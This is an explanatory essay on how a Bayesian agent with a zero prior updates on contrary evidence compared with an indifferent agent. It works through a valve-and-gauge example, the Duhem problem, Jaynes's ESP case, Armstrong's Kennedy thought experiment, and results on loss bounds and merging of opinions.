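# How an agent with a zero prior responds to contrary evidence, compared with an agent that is indifferent

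## What does it mean to give a possibility zero probability?

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree. An agent is a person or anything else that forms beliefs and makes choices. It gives each claim a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. Decision theory studies what an agent with those probabilities should do.

Two agents look at a gauge, which shows that a valve was open at noon. The zero-prior agent gave this possibility a probability of exactly zero before it looked, and no reading can change that, so it has to explain the reading in some other way, for instance by supposing that the gauge is stuck. The indifferent agent accepts that the valve was probably open, but it values all outcomes equally if the valve was open, so its choices matter to it only in the unlikely case that the gauge is wrong. Both agents therefore seem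 to plan for a faulty gauge. Whether they behave alike depends on how each forms beliefs and ranks outcomes, and we need some definitions to work that out.

### Credence, evidence and utility

A credence is the probability that an agent gives to a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses a simplified link to betting, in which an agent with credence 0.75 in a claim should find it acceptable to pay up to $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true. At credence 0, the acceptable price is $0. The link is imperfect, since somebody who hates the anxiety of gambling may refuse a good bet. An agent's credences in a claim and in its negation must also add up to 1. Credence 0.1 in rain therefore goes with credence 0.9 in no rain, and credence 0 in rain goes with certainty that it will stay dry.

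The *Probability* section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives an example in which someone rolls a fair die. Alice sees that it has landed on six and tells Bob only that the number is even, while Chris hears nothing. Alice's credence in "six" is now 1, Bob's is 1/3 (if he believes Alice), and Chris's is still 1/6.

Take Bob. His prior, meaning his credence before the evidence, was 1/6. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true: "even" has likelihood 1 if the die shows six and likelihood 0 if it shows three. His posterior is his credence after taking in the evidence, and he reaches it by conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for learning. On learning E, an agent replaces its credence in a hypothesis H, written P(H), with

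P(H|E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

For Bob this is (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3. He can get the same result in two steps. He first sets his credence in each outcome that conflicts with the evidence (one, three and five) to zero. He then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they add up to 1. Here the factor is 2, so his credences in two, four and six each go from 1/6 to 1/3. Their relative sizes do not change, because the evidence fits all three outcomes equally well.

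A utility is a number that measures how much an agent prefers an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The basic advice in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Seat belts, another example from the textbook, show how a zero probability affects this calculation. Suppose that the discomfort of wearing a belt lowers a driver's utility by 1 unit, that the belt prevents a loss of 6,000 units if there is a crash, and that the chance of a crash is 0.001. The belt then brings an expected gain of 0.001 × 6,000 − 1 = 5 units, so the driver should wear it. A driver who is certain that there will be no crash gets 0 × 6,000 − 1 = −1 and leaves it off, however terrible the injuries might be. A driver who accepts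 that there is a risk but is indifferent between crashing with a belt and crashing without one also leaves it off.

### Why zero stays zero

Call the possibility in question W. If an agent's credence in W is exactly zero, then conditionalization can never raise it. The proof takes two lines:

1. P(W) = P(W and E) + P(W and not-E) = 0, and neither term can be negative, so P(W and E) = 0.
2. If P(E) is positive, then P(W|E) = P(W and E) / P(E) = 0 / P(E) = 0.

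The proof does not depend on what E is or how well E would fit with W. It also covers any number of updates. The posterior after the first piece of evidence is zero and becomes the new prior, so the same two lines apply to each later piece, provided that piece has positive credence when it arrives. Updating on all the evidence at once gives the same result, because a thousand readings together can be treated as a single E.

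Suppose a fourth person, Dana, is certain that this die never lands on six and spreads her credence evenly over the other five faces, 1/5 each. When she too hears that the number is even, she rules out one, three and five and multiplies her remaining credences by 5/2 so that they add up to 1. Her credences in two and four rise to 1/2 each, but her credence in six stays at 0, because 0 × 5/2 is 0, even though the same evidence doubled Bob's credence in six.

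The two-line proof does not use Bayes' theorem, P(W|E) = P(E|W) × P(W) / P(E), because the theorem requires the likelihood P(E|W). If P(W) = 0, the ratio that would give this likelihood is 0/0, so we can't simply put a prior of zero into the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theorem only for hypotheses with nonzero credence.

It would still be odd if an agent could have no view about what to expect given a claim that it rates at zero. Suppose someone spreads her credence evenly over all the possible biases of a coin, from 0 to 1. Her credence that the bias lies in an interval equals the interval's length, so her credence that it is exactly 0.5 is zero. Yet on the supposition that the coin is fair, her credence in heads on the next toss is surely 0.5. One response, which goes back to Popper and Rényi, treats conditional credences as basic instead of computing them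 from ratios. Myrvold (2014) reviews the pitfalls of allowing zero-probability conditions and concludes that the problems mostly outweigh the benefits. The dispute is fairly harmless for a gauge, because how often it gives a certain reading when a valve is open depends on how the gauge works, and even an agent who is sure that the valve was closed can know that frequency.

The coin example also shows that an agent can give a possibility zero probability without being convinced that it is false. The person in the example gives zero to a fair coin only because she has spread her credence over infinitely many possible biases, and no single bias gets a positive share. Her credence that the bias lies between 0.49 and 0.51 is 0.02, and it can grow with every toss. A valve at noon was either open or closed, so giving zero to "open" means being certain that it was closed. The textbook uses probability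 zero in this second sense, to mean that the agent believes the claim is definitely false. Bayesians disagree about whether an agent is ever justified in such certainty about a contingent matter.

### Zero for a hypothesis and zero for an observation

The proof requires only that P(E) be positive. Pruss (2021) notes in *On two arguments for Bayesian regularity* that evidence could raise a hypothesis's probability from zero only if the agent had also given the evidence zero probability. Conditionalization is then undefined, because it would require dividing by zero.

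We need to distinguish an agent that rules out a hypothesis from one that rules out an observation. According to Pruss, a being like us could have as evidence that a multimeter looks as if it is showing 3.1 volts, but not the whole of relativity theory. People observe readings and photographs, and reason from these to the theory. Someone could therefore give relativity zero credence and still give positive credence to every observation they might ever make. That person could conditionalize on any of these observations, and their credence in relativity would stay at zero.

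Much depends, then, on exactly what an agent learns. Suppose Alice tells Dana that the die landed on six. If we describe Dana's evidence as "the die landed on six", she has learned something to which she gave zero probability, and the rule doesn't determine her new credences. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, expressly leave open how an agent should revise its credences in such a case. But if her evidence is "Alice said that it landed on six", Dana can conditionalize on it in the ordinary way, as long as she thought it at all possible that Alice would lie or misread the die. Her credence in six then remains zero.

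The second description is usually better. An agent's evidence is a remark, a reading or an image, and there is normally some chance, however small, of getting it even if what it indicates is false.

### Never having thought of it

An agent may also have no credence in a hypothesis because the hypothesis has never occurred to it. Economists call this unawareness, and it is easy to mistake for a credence of zero, since in both cases the possibility plays no part in the agent's plans. *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability* (Li, 2008) mentions the insurance companies of the 1970s, which were unaware of how lead-based paint affects the human body. The danger had never occurred to them, so they had not ruled it out.

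Li's main conceptual point is that someone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of its negation. A person who has never thought of earthquakes has no opinion on "there will be an earthquake" or on "there will be no earthquake". But an agent that gives an earthquake zero probability must give its absence probability 1, because the two must add up to 1. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, makes the same distinction and adds that the agent with zero credence would happily stake all its wealth on the event not happening. The unaware agent has no prior for the event, "not even zero probability".

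In practice, being unaware of a possibility can look much like giving it zero probability. Li allows for cases in which a person not only overlooks earthquakes but plans, without noticing it, as if there will be none. How far an observer could tell the two states apart from choices alone is a separate problem. The difference is clear, however, when somebody asks a question. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) uses the example "Have you considered that…?" Such a question carries no information about whether the possibility is real, so an agent that has already ruled it out has no reason to change its beliefs. An unaware agent realizes that it had left something out, and may reassess everything.

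This reassessment is a different operation from conditionalization. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of someone wondering what film the local cinema will show tonight. She has considered thrillers and comedies, in French or in German, and then realizes that it could be a drama. Her list of possibilities has grown, though she has not learned that any of the old ones is true or false, and she must now decide how much credence to give the new one. The economists Karni and Vierø proposed that she should keep the ratios between her old credences, so that if she thought German twice as likely as French, she should still think so. Steele and Stefánsson deny that rationality always requires this. Even where the rule holds, it does not determine how much credence drama should get, and the amount could be large. An agent that gave drama zero credence from the start cannot raise it this way, because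 drama is not a new possibility for that agent.

Having no data in favour of a possibility is different from never having thought of it. Someone may consider that a valve could open, watch it for a month and never see it open. The textbook section *Learning Probabilities* rejects a zero probability in this case, because zero means that the event is impossible, and a month without seeing the valve open does not show that.

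### The valve example

In the running example, W is the claim "the valve was open at noon". The agents look at the gauge after noon, so nothing they do can affect whether W is true. The gauge shows the valve's position at noon unless it is stuck on "open", which has probability 0.01 and is independent of the valve's position.

The evidence E is the reading "open". Its likelihood is 1 if W is true, because the gauge would show "open" whether it was working or stuck. If W is false, its likelihood is 0.01, because only a stuck gauge would show "open".

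Three agents see this reading. The ordinary agent, included for comparison, has a prior of 0.1 on W and cares in the normal way about what happens if W is true. The zero-prior agent also has normal concerns, but its prior on W is 0. The indifferent agent has the same credences as the ordinary agent but assigns the same utility, c, to every world in which W is true. Before anyone looks at the gauge, their credences are as follows.

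| Valve at noon | Gauge | Reading | Ordinary and indifferent agents | Zero-prior agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | working | "open" | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 | 0 |
| open | stuck | "open" | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | 0 |
| closed | stuck | "open" | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.01 |
| closed | working | "closed" | 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 | 0.99 |

The first three rows add up to each agent's credence that the gauge will show "open". This is 0.109 for the ordinary and indifferent agents. For the zero-prior agent it is 0.01, all of which comes from the possibility of a stuck gauge. Because that credence is positive, the zero-prior agent can conditionalize on an "open" reading, as the other two can.

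## Will the agent blame its senses when the evidence contradicts it?

Suppose the gauge shows "open". Each agent conditionalizes on this reading, which rules out the last row of the table.

The ordinary agent's remaining credences add up to 0.109. The rows in which the valve was open account for 0.100 of this, so its credence in W is now 0.100 / 0.109 = 0.917, up from 0.1. The rows in which the gauge is stuck account for 0.010, so its credence in a stuck gauge is 0.010 / 0.109 = 0.092, up from 0.01. (These two credences sum to slightly more than 1 because the gauge could be stuck on "open" while the valve was open.) The indifferent agent has the same credences, so it also believes the valve was probably open.

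The zero-prior agent has one row left, in which the valve was closed and the gauge is stuck. Its credence in that row rises from 0.01 to 0.01 / 0.01 = 1. Before the reading, it was 99% confident that the gauge worked, and now it is certain that the gauge is faulty. It reaches this conclusion only because the example so far includes no other way for a closed valve to produce an "open" reading.

### How the agent divides the blame

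Suppose technicians sometimes check the wiring by sending the gauge a test signal that makes it show "open". They do this only when the valve is closed, in which case the probability of a test is 0.04, and a test never coincides with a fault. The agents' credences before and after an "open" reading are then as follows.

| Explanation of the reading | Ordinary agent, before | Ordinary agent, after | Zero-prior agent, before | Zero-prior agent, after |
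|---|---|---|---|---|
| valve open | 0.100 | 0.690 | 0 | 0 |
| valve closed, test signal | 0.036 | 0.248 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| valve closed, gauge stuck | 0.009 | 0.062 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

The zero-prior agent now has credence 0.8 that the gauge works and was responding to a test. If the valve was open, the agent is wrong about what caused the reading, but it mostly trusts the gauge. It has more reason to check the maintenance log than to order a new gauge.

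The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem. List the ways in which W could be false as H1, H2 and so on, so that exactly one of them is true if W is false. The P(E) in the theorem is then the sum of P(H1 and E), P(H2 and E) and so on, plus P(W and E). For the zero-prior agent P(W and E) is 0, so its credence in any one of these ways, Hi, becomes

P(Hi|E) = P(Hi) × P(E|Hi) / [P(H1) × P(E|H1) + P(H2) × P(E|H2) + …].

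The agent divides all its credence among the explanations other than W, in proportion to each one's prior times its likelihood. It blames its senses only to the extent that this product is higher for a sensory error than for the other explanations.

The zero-prior agent and the ordinary agent weigh these other explanations against each other in the same way if they started with the same relative priors. In the table, both rate a test signal four times as probable as a stuck gauge. But the ordinary agent has a credence of 0.31 to divide among the explanations, while the zero-prior agent has 1. The zero-prior agent would give all of its credence to these explanations however poor they were, even if the only one left made the reading a one-in-a-million coincidence.

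In *Imaginary Foundations*, Schwarz (2018) reaches a formula of the same form by asking how we should design a robot that looks for mushrooms or tennis balls. Different scenes can cause the same visual signal, so the robot can't tell from the signal alone what is in front of it. For example, a red cube under white light can look the same as a white cube under red light. One solution is a sensor model, which gives the probability of each signal in each state of the world. The robot combines these likelihoods with its prior credences. If such a robot had a prior of zero on red cubes and was shown one, it would conclude that the cube was white and the light was red, without supposing that anything was wrong with its camera.

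There is another view of perception on which the agent could not reason like this. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey allowed an experience to change credences directly, without making anything certain. A glimpse of a tablecloth in a dim room might give someone credence 0.6 that it is green and 0.4 that it is blue. A look at the gauge might similarly put credence 0.95 on "the valve was open", whatever the agent believed before. Schwarz objects that the effect of an experience should depend on the agent's other beliefs. Someone who suspects that a film crew is staging a rain scene outside should not respond to the sight of rain as other people do. A second look at the tablecloth from the same spot should also add very little, and a rule that assigns fixed credences to each type of experience cannot take this into account. (Jeffrey's rule also requires credences conditional on "open", which the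 ratio formula leaves undefined for the zero-prior agent.)

Schwarz's robot conditionalizes on the signal itself, as the zero-prior agent does on the reading.

### The Duhem problem

Scientists face the same choice when an experiment contradicts a theory. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a theory yields a prediction only together with auxiliary assumptions, for instance about how the instruments work and which outside influences are negligible. The Duhem problem is that a failed prediction shows that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which.

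The faulty auxiliary assumption may be about something other than the senses. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) gives the example of Uranus, whose orbit seemed to conflict with Newton's theory of gravitation until Le Verrier and Adams suggested in 1845 that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Astronomers found that planet, Neptune, a year later. Le Verrier then proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, and several observers reported seeing it. But Vulcan does not exist, and the oddity remained unexplained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory.

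Jon Dorling proposed a Bayesian solution to Duhem's problem in 1979 and refined it in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). His main case is the long-term speeding-up of the moon's motion. Laplace had derived it from Newton's theory, and astronomers celebrated this as a triumph. Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's work, which meant that the same observations conflicted with the theory. Astronomers treated the conflict as a minor embarrassment. They kept the theory and gave up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter.

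Dorling's figures can be used to check whether that was dogmatic. He gives a typical astronomer of the period a credence of 0.9 in Newton's theory and, independently, 0.6 in the auxiliary assumption. He estimates that only 1/50 of the astronomer's credence in rival theories went to those under which an effect of this kind would occur if the auxiliary assumption were true. If the auxiliary assumption was false, an unknown influence was at work, and the observation was equally probable whether or not Newton was right. The following table applies the rule for dividing credence to these figures, with the largest likelihood set at 1 because only their relative sizes matter.

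| Newton's theory | Auxiliary assumption | Prior | Relative likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.897 |
| false | true | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0012 | 0.003 |
| false | false | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.100 |

The astronomer's credence in Newton's theory falls from 0.9 to 0.897, while credence in the auxiliary assumption falls from 0.6 to 0.003. An astronomer who reasons this way puts nearly all the blame on the auxiliary assumption, even without a zero prior on Newton being wrong.

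The auxiliary assumption loses more credence than Newton's theory mainly because the theory's rivals predict the observation so badly. The auxiliary assumption's lower prior matters much less, as Dorling shows. If we swap the priors, so that Newton's theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary assumption at 0.9, the theory still falls only to 0.56, while the auxiliary assumption drops to 0.067. But if every rival, together with the auxiliary assumption, predicted the observation outright, the swapped priors would leave Newton's theory at 0.13 and the auxiliary assumption at 0.78.

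The valve example belongs to this last type. The theory is "the valve was closed", and the auxiliary assumption is "the gauge works". We can leave out the test signal here. The only rival to the theory is W, which predicts an "open" reading with certainty. For such cases Dorling uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The evidence multiplies the odds on the auxiliary assumption by the prior probability that the theory is false. The ordinary agent's odds on a working gauge therefore fall from 99 to 99 × 0.1 = 9.9, a credence of 0.908, while the zero-prior agent's odds fall to 99 × 0 = 0.

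The calculation depends on inputs that Dorling admits are guesses about how astronomers would have bet. He thinks their credence in the auxiliary assumption ranged from a little below a half to about 0.99, but argues that the assumption takes most of the blame across that whole range. The same treatment can also count heavily against a theory. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism, and Dorling argues that the failure of this prediction severely damages Marx's theory, because rival theories made the observed improvement more or less certain.

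Michael Strevens later offered a simpler formula, which Gershman uses. Write h for the central hypothesis, a for the auxiliary one and d for the data, and suppose that d affects h only by ruling out the combination of h and a. Then

P(h|d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a|h)] / [1 − P(a|h) × P(h)].

The valve example meets this condition exactly. With P(h) = 0.9 and P(a|h) = 0.99, the formula gives 0.083 for "closed", which matches the ordinary agent's 0.917 for W. But for the moon, the formula gives 0.78 instead of Dorling's 0.897, because it treats the rival theories as if they all predicted the observation. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares the two models and favors Dorling's.

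### Mrs Stewart's card guesses

E. T. Jaynes discusses far stronger evidence than one gauge reading in *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory*. In a published experiment on extrasensory perception (ESP), Gloria Stewart tried to guess cards, with a 0.2 chance of being right by luck each time. The expected score from luck over 37,100 trials was about 7,420, with a standard deviation of 77. She reportedly scored 9,410, which is 25.8 standard deviations above that.

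If luck and telepathy were the only possible explanations, someone whose prior for telepathy was not especially small would end up with a posterior so close to 1 that its decimal form starts with over 100 nines. But Jaynes has only a report of the experiment. Somebody may have made mistakes in the records or left out Mrs Stewart's bad days. She may have used a small mirror, or the experimenters may have invented the data. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", whether or not anyone intended it, and supposes that each would make the reported score about as probable as real telepathy would. Since he considers each of them more probable than telepathy to begin with, each remains more probable afterwards.

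Jaynes gives −100 decibels as his prior for ESP, or odds of about 1 in 10 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that his prior for deception of any kind was 1 in 1,000. Such a score practically rules out luck, so deception is now about 10 million times as probable as ESP. The probability of deception rises from 0.001 to almost 1, while that of ESP ends up at about 1 in 10 million.

Jaynes's claim that such reports have the opposite of their intended effect is a little too strong for the case he describes. In these figures telepathy became a thousand times more probable, but its probability can't rise any further while deception explains the score equally well. The evidence would lower the probability of telepathy only if deception explained it better. Dorling imagines a subject who guesses a thousand cards correctly. Defenders of ESP say that it depends on delicate psychological conditions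 that are almost never ideal, so even on their own theory a perfect score is extremely unlikely. A cheat could easily produce one, so Dorling concludes that such a result would discredit ESP.

Jaynes ends up close to where a zero-prior agent would be, but he denies that he ruled out telepathy from the start, so evidence could still change his mind. He says that advocates of ESP must bring the reader's total prior for deception below the prior for ESP. He had met similar disbelief himself when he and G. L. Bretthorst developed a method of analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. Other researchers did not believe them at first, though he thinks a claim of a 50% improvement would have convinced people at once. They then gave away their computer programs so that doubters could try the method on data of their own choosing, and it won acceptance. If the doubters had given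 the claimed improvement a prior of exactly zero, their own successful tests would only have led them to look for another fault.

People can also reasonably doubt a report that turns out to be true. When Laplace was young, educated people dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as folklore. In 1803 a fall at Laigle left fragments that French scientists could study, and Laplace was among those who changed their minds.

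### Do people explain evidence away like this?

Gershman argues that much human stubbornness could come from rational updating of this kind if two conditions hold. The person must start with a strong belief in the central hypothesis and must tend to come up with auxiliary hypotheses that make the surprising observation highly probable. He thinks people meet the second condition because they expect only a few explanations to be serious candidates (sparsity) and expect causes to produce their effects nearly every time (determinism).

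The valve example shows why determinism matters. If a faulty gauge showed "open" only half the time, a fault would explain the reading less well, and the ordinary agent's credence in W would rise to 0.957 instead of 0.917. The zero-prior agent, with no test signal to consider, would still be certain of a fault. It does not need Gershman's second condition, because it never compares the fault with W.

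As evidence for sparsity, Gershman cites a 2009 study in which Perfors and Navarro asked people to make up concepts that apply to numbers from 1 to 1,000. Of these concepts, 83% covered no more than a fifth of the numbers. For determinism, he cites a 2006 experiment in which Schulz and Sommerville showed four-year-olds a cause that worked only sometimes. The children inferred that something hidden was blocking it. The evidence on sparsity is less settled. Yeung and Griffiths found in 2015 that people prefer near-deterministic causes but found no preference for sparse ones, while other experiments suggest that both preferences are needed to explain people's causal judgments.

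Some of the cases Gershman collects closely resemble the gauge. Middle-school students watched two blocks of different weights fall from the same height and land together. Some decided that the blocks had landed at different times but that the difference was too small to see. These students doubted their eyes, like an agent that blames a stuck gauge. Others trusted what they saw and explained it by deciding that the blocks weighed the same, whatever the teacher claimed.

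In a 1979 study, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two fictional studies to read, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Both groups became more convinced of what they already believed. Many psychologists took this as a sign of irrationality, but Jern and colleagues showed in 2014 that a Bayesian reader could respond in the same way by suspecting researchers of distorting or selecting their findings. The behaviour is therefore compatible with rational updating, but Gershman accepts that it could also come from motivated reasoning, in which people believe what they would like to be true.

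Gershman and his colleagues Dorfman, Bhui and Hughes ran a more direct test in 2018. Participants played prospectors who chose between two mines, each with a fixed chance of yielding gold or rocks. In one condition a tycoon sometimes secretly replaced what was in the mine with gold, and in the other a bandit sometimes replaced it with rocks. Rocks found in the tycoon condition must have come from the mine, but those found in the bandit condition may have been put there by the bandit. A Bayesian should therefore learn more from rocks in the tycoon condition, and participants did. They also showed an overall bias towards good news, which the instructions alone do not explain. Because the experimenters controlled what participants had reason to suspect, this is better evidence for Gershman's account than the death-penalty study.

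Critics of Bayesian psychology, including Marcus and Davis (2013) and Bowers and Davis (2012), object that a researcher can fit almost any behaviour by choosing convenient priors and likelihoods. Gershman replies that if we measure a person's prior and likelihood independently, Bayes' theorem allows only one posterior, and we can check whether the person arrives at it. In such tests, people typically use both the prior and the likelihood but do not follow the theorem exactly. Gershman acknowledges that nobody had yet done a systematic study of this kind on auxiliary hypotheses, and that whether people are rational in this way is unresolved.

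He advises working on the auxiliary hypotheses of the person you want to persuade, since attacking the central belief directly will achieve little. An engineer could do this with the ordinary agent by proving that the gauge is sound, which would raise its credence in W. The zero-prior agent would accept the same proof and become certain that somebody had sent a test signal.

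## What does the agent come to believe as the evidence accumulates?

After a single reading, the zero-prior agent divides its credence among the explanations other than W, such as a stuck gauge or a test signal. If further evidence fits some of these explanations badly, the agent's credence moves to others. Stuart Armstrong is an AI safety researcher, and some of his designs require an agent to believe something false. He illustrates where these shifts in credence could end with an agent that gives zero prior probability to anybody ever having assassinated President Kennedy.

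### The Kennedy case

If this agent had run security in Dallas, it would have sent every guard home, because it gives zero probability to anyone killing the president. After the shooting, it explains away each item of evidence separately. The films are fakes or people have misread them, the witnesses are deluded, and the body belongs to a twin or an actor. The agent has to distrust even the rival conspiracy theories, because in all of them somebody killed the president.

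Faking all this evidence would require a vast and very competent conspiracy. The agent tries to expose it and fails. It gradually stops expecting anyone to confess and starts to expect that the next piece of evidence will also point to an assassination, because conspirators who have faked everything so well will presumably continue. Its predictions therefore move towards everyone else's, although its belief about Kennedy has not changed.

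Armstrong suggests that if the investigation is thorough enough, the agent will start to find a miracle more likely than a perfect conspiracy. For example, Oswald may have fired and missed just as the president's head exploded from unrelated natural causes. The agent may then expect miracles elsewhere, but when it looks for them and finds none, it concludes that there was a single miracle, which left no physical trace and will never recur. From then on, it predicts the future almost exactly as an ordinary agent does. Armstrong calls the miracle a "scrambling point" because two different pasts lead through it to the same future.

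A reader asked Armstrong whether such an agent could get into trouble by investigating too little. He replied that its error is greatest after a moderate amount of investigation. Most people could disbelieve in the assassination without much effect on their lives. An agent that investigates a little comes to believe in extremely efficient government conspiracies. One that investigates further comes to believe in miracles in general, and only a massive investigation narrows this to belief in one specific miracle. The disbelief causes trouble when the assassination matters to something the agent has to predict and the agent has few other relevant observations.

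Armstrong gives no figures here, and whether and when each stage arrives depends on them. We can supply some with the valve example.

### Several gauges

Suppose the valve has several gauges. Each is stuck on "open" with probability 0.01, independently of the others. There is also a probability of 0.0001 that somebody has tampered with all of them, in which case every gauge shows "open" whatever the valve's position. We can leave out the test signal. The agents read the gauges one after another, and each shows "open".

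The zero-prior agent is certain that the valve was closed. On that assumption, n readings of "open" have probability 1 if there was tampering and 0.01ⁿ if there was not. Its credence in tampering after n readings is therefore

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.01ⁿ).

The table gives this credence and each agent's credence that the next gauge will show "open". The ordinary agent also allows for tampering but has a prior of 0.1 on W.

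| "Open" readings so far | Zero-prior agent: tampering | Zero-prior agent: next gauge "open" | Ordinary agent: next gauge "open" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.918 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.505 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.99999 |

After one reading, the zero-prior agent thinks the gauge is probably stuck, and it expects the next one to show "closed". The probability of two gauges being stuck by coincidence is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, the same as the prior probability of tampering, so after two readings its credence is split about evenly between the two explanations. After a third reading, it considers tampering 99% probable. Its credence in W is zero throughout, while the ordinary agent's has risen to 0.999. The two agents now make nearly the same prediction about the fourth gauge, the zero-prior agent because it believes the gauges were tampered with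 and the ordinary agent because it believes the valve was open.

The gap between the two agents' predictions is about 0.10 before the first reading, 0.90 after it, 0.49 after the second and 0.01 after the third. It is widest after the first reading because the ordinary agent learns a great deal from that reading and the zero-prior agent learns almost nothing. This fits Armstrong's remark about moderate investigation if we take the ordinary agent as the standard, but the zero-prior agent's predictions get closer to what the gauges show with every reading.

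To get from the conspiracy to the miracle, we need evidence that counts against a saboteur. Suppose that ten gauges have shown "open" and that the agent now searches for traces of tampering. If somebody did tamper with the gauges, each search has an even chance of finding a trace. The agent also gives a prior of one in a billion to a freak event that made all the gauges show "open" and left no trace. (Ten separate faults would have probability 10⁻²⁰, so we can ignore them.)

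Tampering starts out 100,000 times as probable as the freak event, and each search that finds nothing halves this ratio. After ten such searches, the agent is still 99% confident of tampering and gives the next search a 49% chance of success. The freak event becomes the more probable explanation after the seventeenth search. After 25 searches, the agent gives the next one only about a 0.15% chance of finding anything. The ordinary agent never expected the searches to find much, because it thought from the start that an open valve was the likely explanation.

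In between, the zero-prior agent could do serious damage by dismissing honest staff or paying for repeated searches. How long this lasts depends mainly on how much less likely the agent initially considers the freak event than the saboteur.

### Why the predictions recover

The recovery in these examples follows from a general result about how wrong a Bayesian agent's predictions can be in total. The result uses log loss, a common way of scoring forecasts. If an agent gave credence p to what then happened, its log loss is −ln p, measured in nats. The loss is 0 for a credence of 1, 0.69 nats for a credence of 0.5, and 4.6 nats for a credence of 0.01. An agent's excess log loss is its total log loss minus that of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities.

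Suppose that one of the hypotheses the agent permits has prior weight w and gives every sequence of observations the same probability as the truth does. The agent's total excess log loss is then at most ln(1/w), for two reasons:

1. The agent's credence in a whole sequence of observations is a weighted average of the probabilities that its hypotheses give to it. One of these hypotheses has weight w and matches the truth, so the agent's credence is at least w times the true probability.
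2. The log losses on the separate observations add up to −ln of the credence in the whole sequence. Multiplying that credence by w adds ln(1/w) to the total, so the agent's total is at most ln(1/w) above the informed forecaster's.

This limit does not depend on the number of observations. *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction* states it as a bound on the expected excess for sequences of zeros and ones. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* covers more general observations and also proves that the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities in a mean-squared sense. Both results assume that the agent considers the true distribution of the observations. The zero-prior agent can meet this condition even though it is wrong about the valve, because tampering gives the gauge readings the same probabilities as an open valve.

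For the gauges, w is 0.0001, so the limit is ln(10,000), or 9.21 nats. The zero-prior agent loses 4.60 nats on the first reading, 3.92 on the second, 0.68 on the third and 0.01 on the fourth. These add up to 9.21, so it can lose almost nothing on later readings. The limit also means the agent can give the actual reading a credence of 0.5 or less at most 13 times, because it loses at least 0.69 nats each time. With these gauges it does so only twice.

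In the version with the searches, the freak event is the permitted hypothesis that fits all the evidence, so the agent's total loss is limited to the natural logarithm of a billion, or 20.7 nats. The agent loses about 9.2 nats on the gauges and the other 11.5 on searches that find nothing.

The limit doesn't show when the losses come or how much harm they do in practice. Over 90% of the loss on the gauges falls on the first two readings, and an agent that has to make an important decision at that point gets no benefit from being right later. The weight w must also belong to a hypothesis that fits all of the evidence. Suppose that an open valve would have filled a tank. After ten readings, the zero-prior agent predicts the eleventh gauge very well, but it expects the tank to be empty unless it thinks the saboteur filled that too. If it gives this a probability of 0.01 given tampering, the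 weight of the hypothesis that fits all of the evidence falls to one in a million and the limit rises to 13.8 nats. When the agent looks into the tank, it is badly surprised again, long after it began to predict the gauges well.

### When do two agents come to agree?

The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem in 1962, known as the merging of opinions. It concerns two agents with different priors who watch the same endless sequence of observations and conditionalize on everything they see. If the second agent gives zero probability to every event that the first gives zero probability, then the second is certain that their probabilities for all future events will become arbitrarily close as the observations continue.

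Mathematicians call this condition absolute continuity of the second agent's probabilities with respect to the first's. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes two agents for whom it holds in both directions as agreeing on which events are possible. They may still disagree about how probable those events are. The theorem requires the condition in only one direction. If we replace the second agent's probabilities with the true ones, the theorem implies that an agent's predictions approach the truth as long as it has not ruled out anything that could really happen, even if it gives some impossible events a positive probability.

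The zero-prior and ordinary agents disagree about whether W is possible. But the theorem concerns the sequence of observations, and they agree about which sequences of gauge readings are possible, including an endless run of "open". Their predictions about the gauges therefore merge, while the zero-prior agent's credence in W stays at 0 and the ordinary agent's rises to almost 1. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between prediction and learning. An agent can predict perfectly without identifying the process that produces its observations, and it cannot identify that process if its model excludes it.

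The condition must hold for endless sequences of evidence as well as finite ones. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture that proves the theorem, considers two agents who watch the same coin. One is certain that it lands heads with probability 0.30, and the other is certain that the probability is 0.75. Both give positive credence to every finite record of tosses, so neither ever sees anything it had ruled out, and both can always conditionalize. But over an endless sequence, one is certain that the share of heads will approach 0.30 and the other that it will approach 0.75, so each has ruled out what the other expects. Their predictions for the next toss always differ by 0.45.

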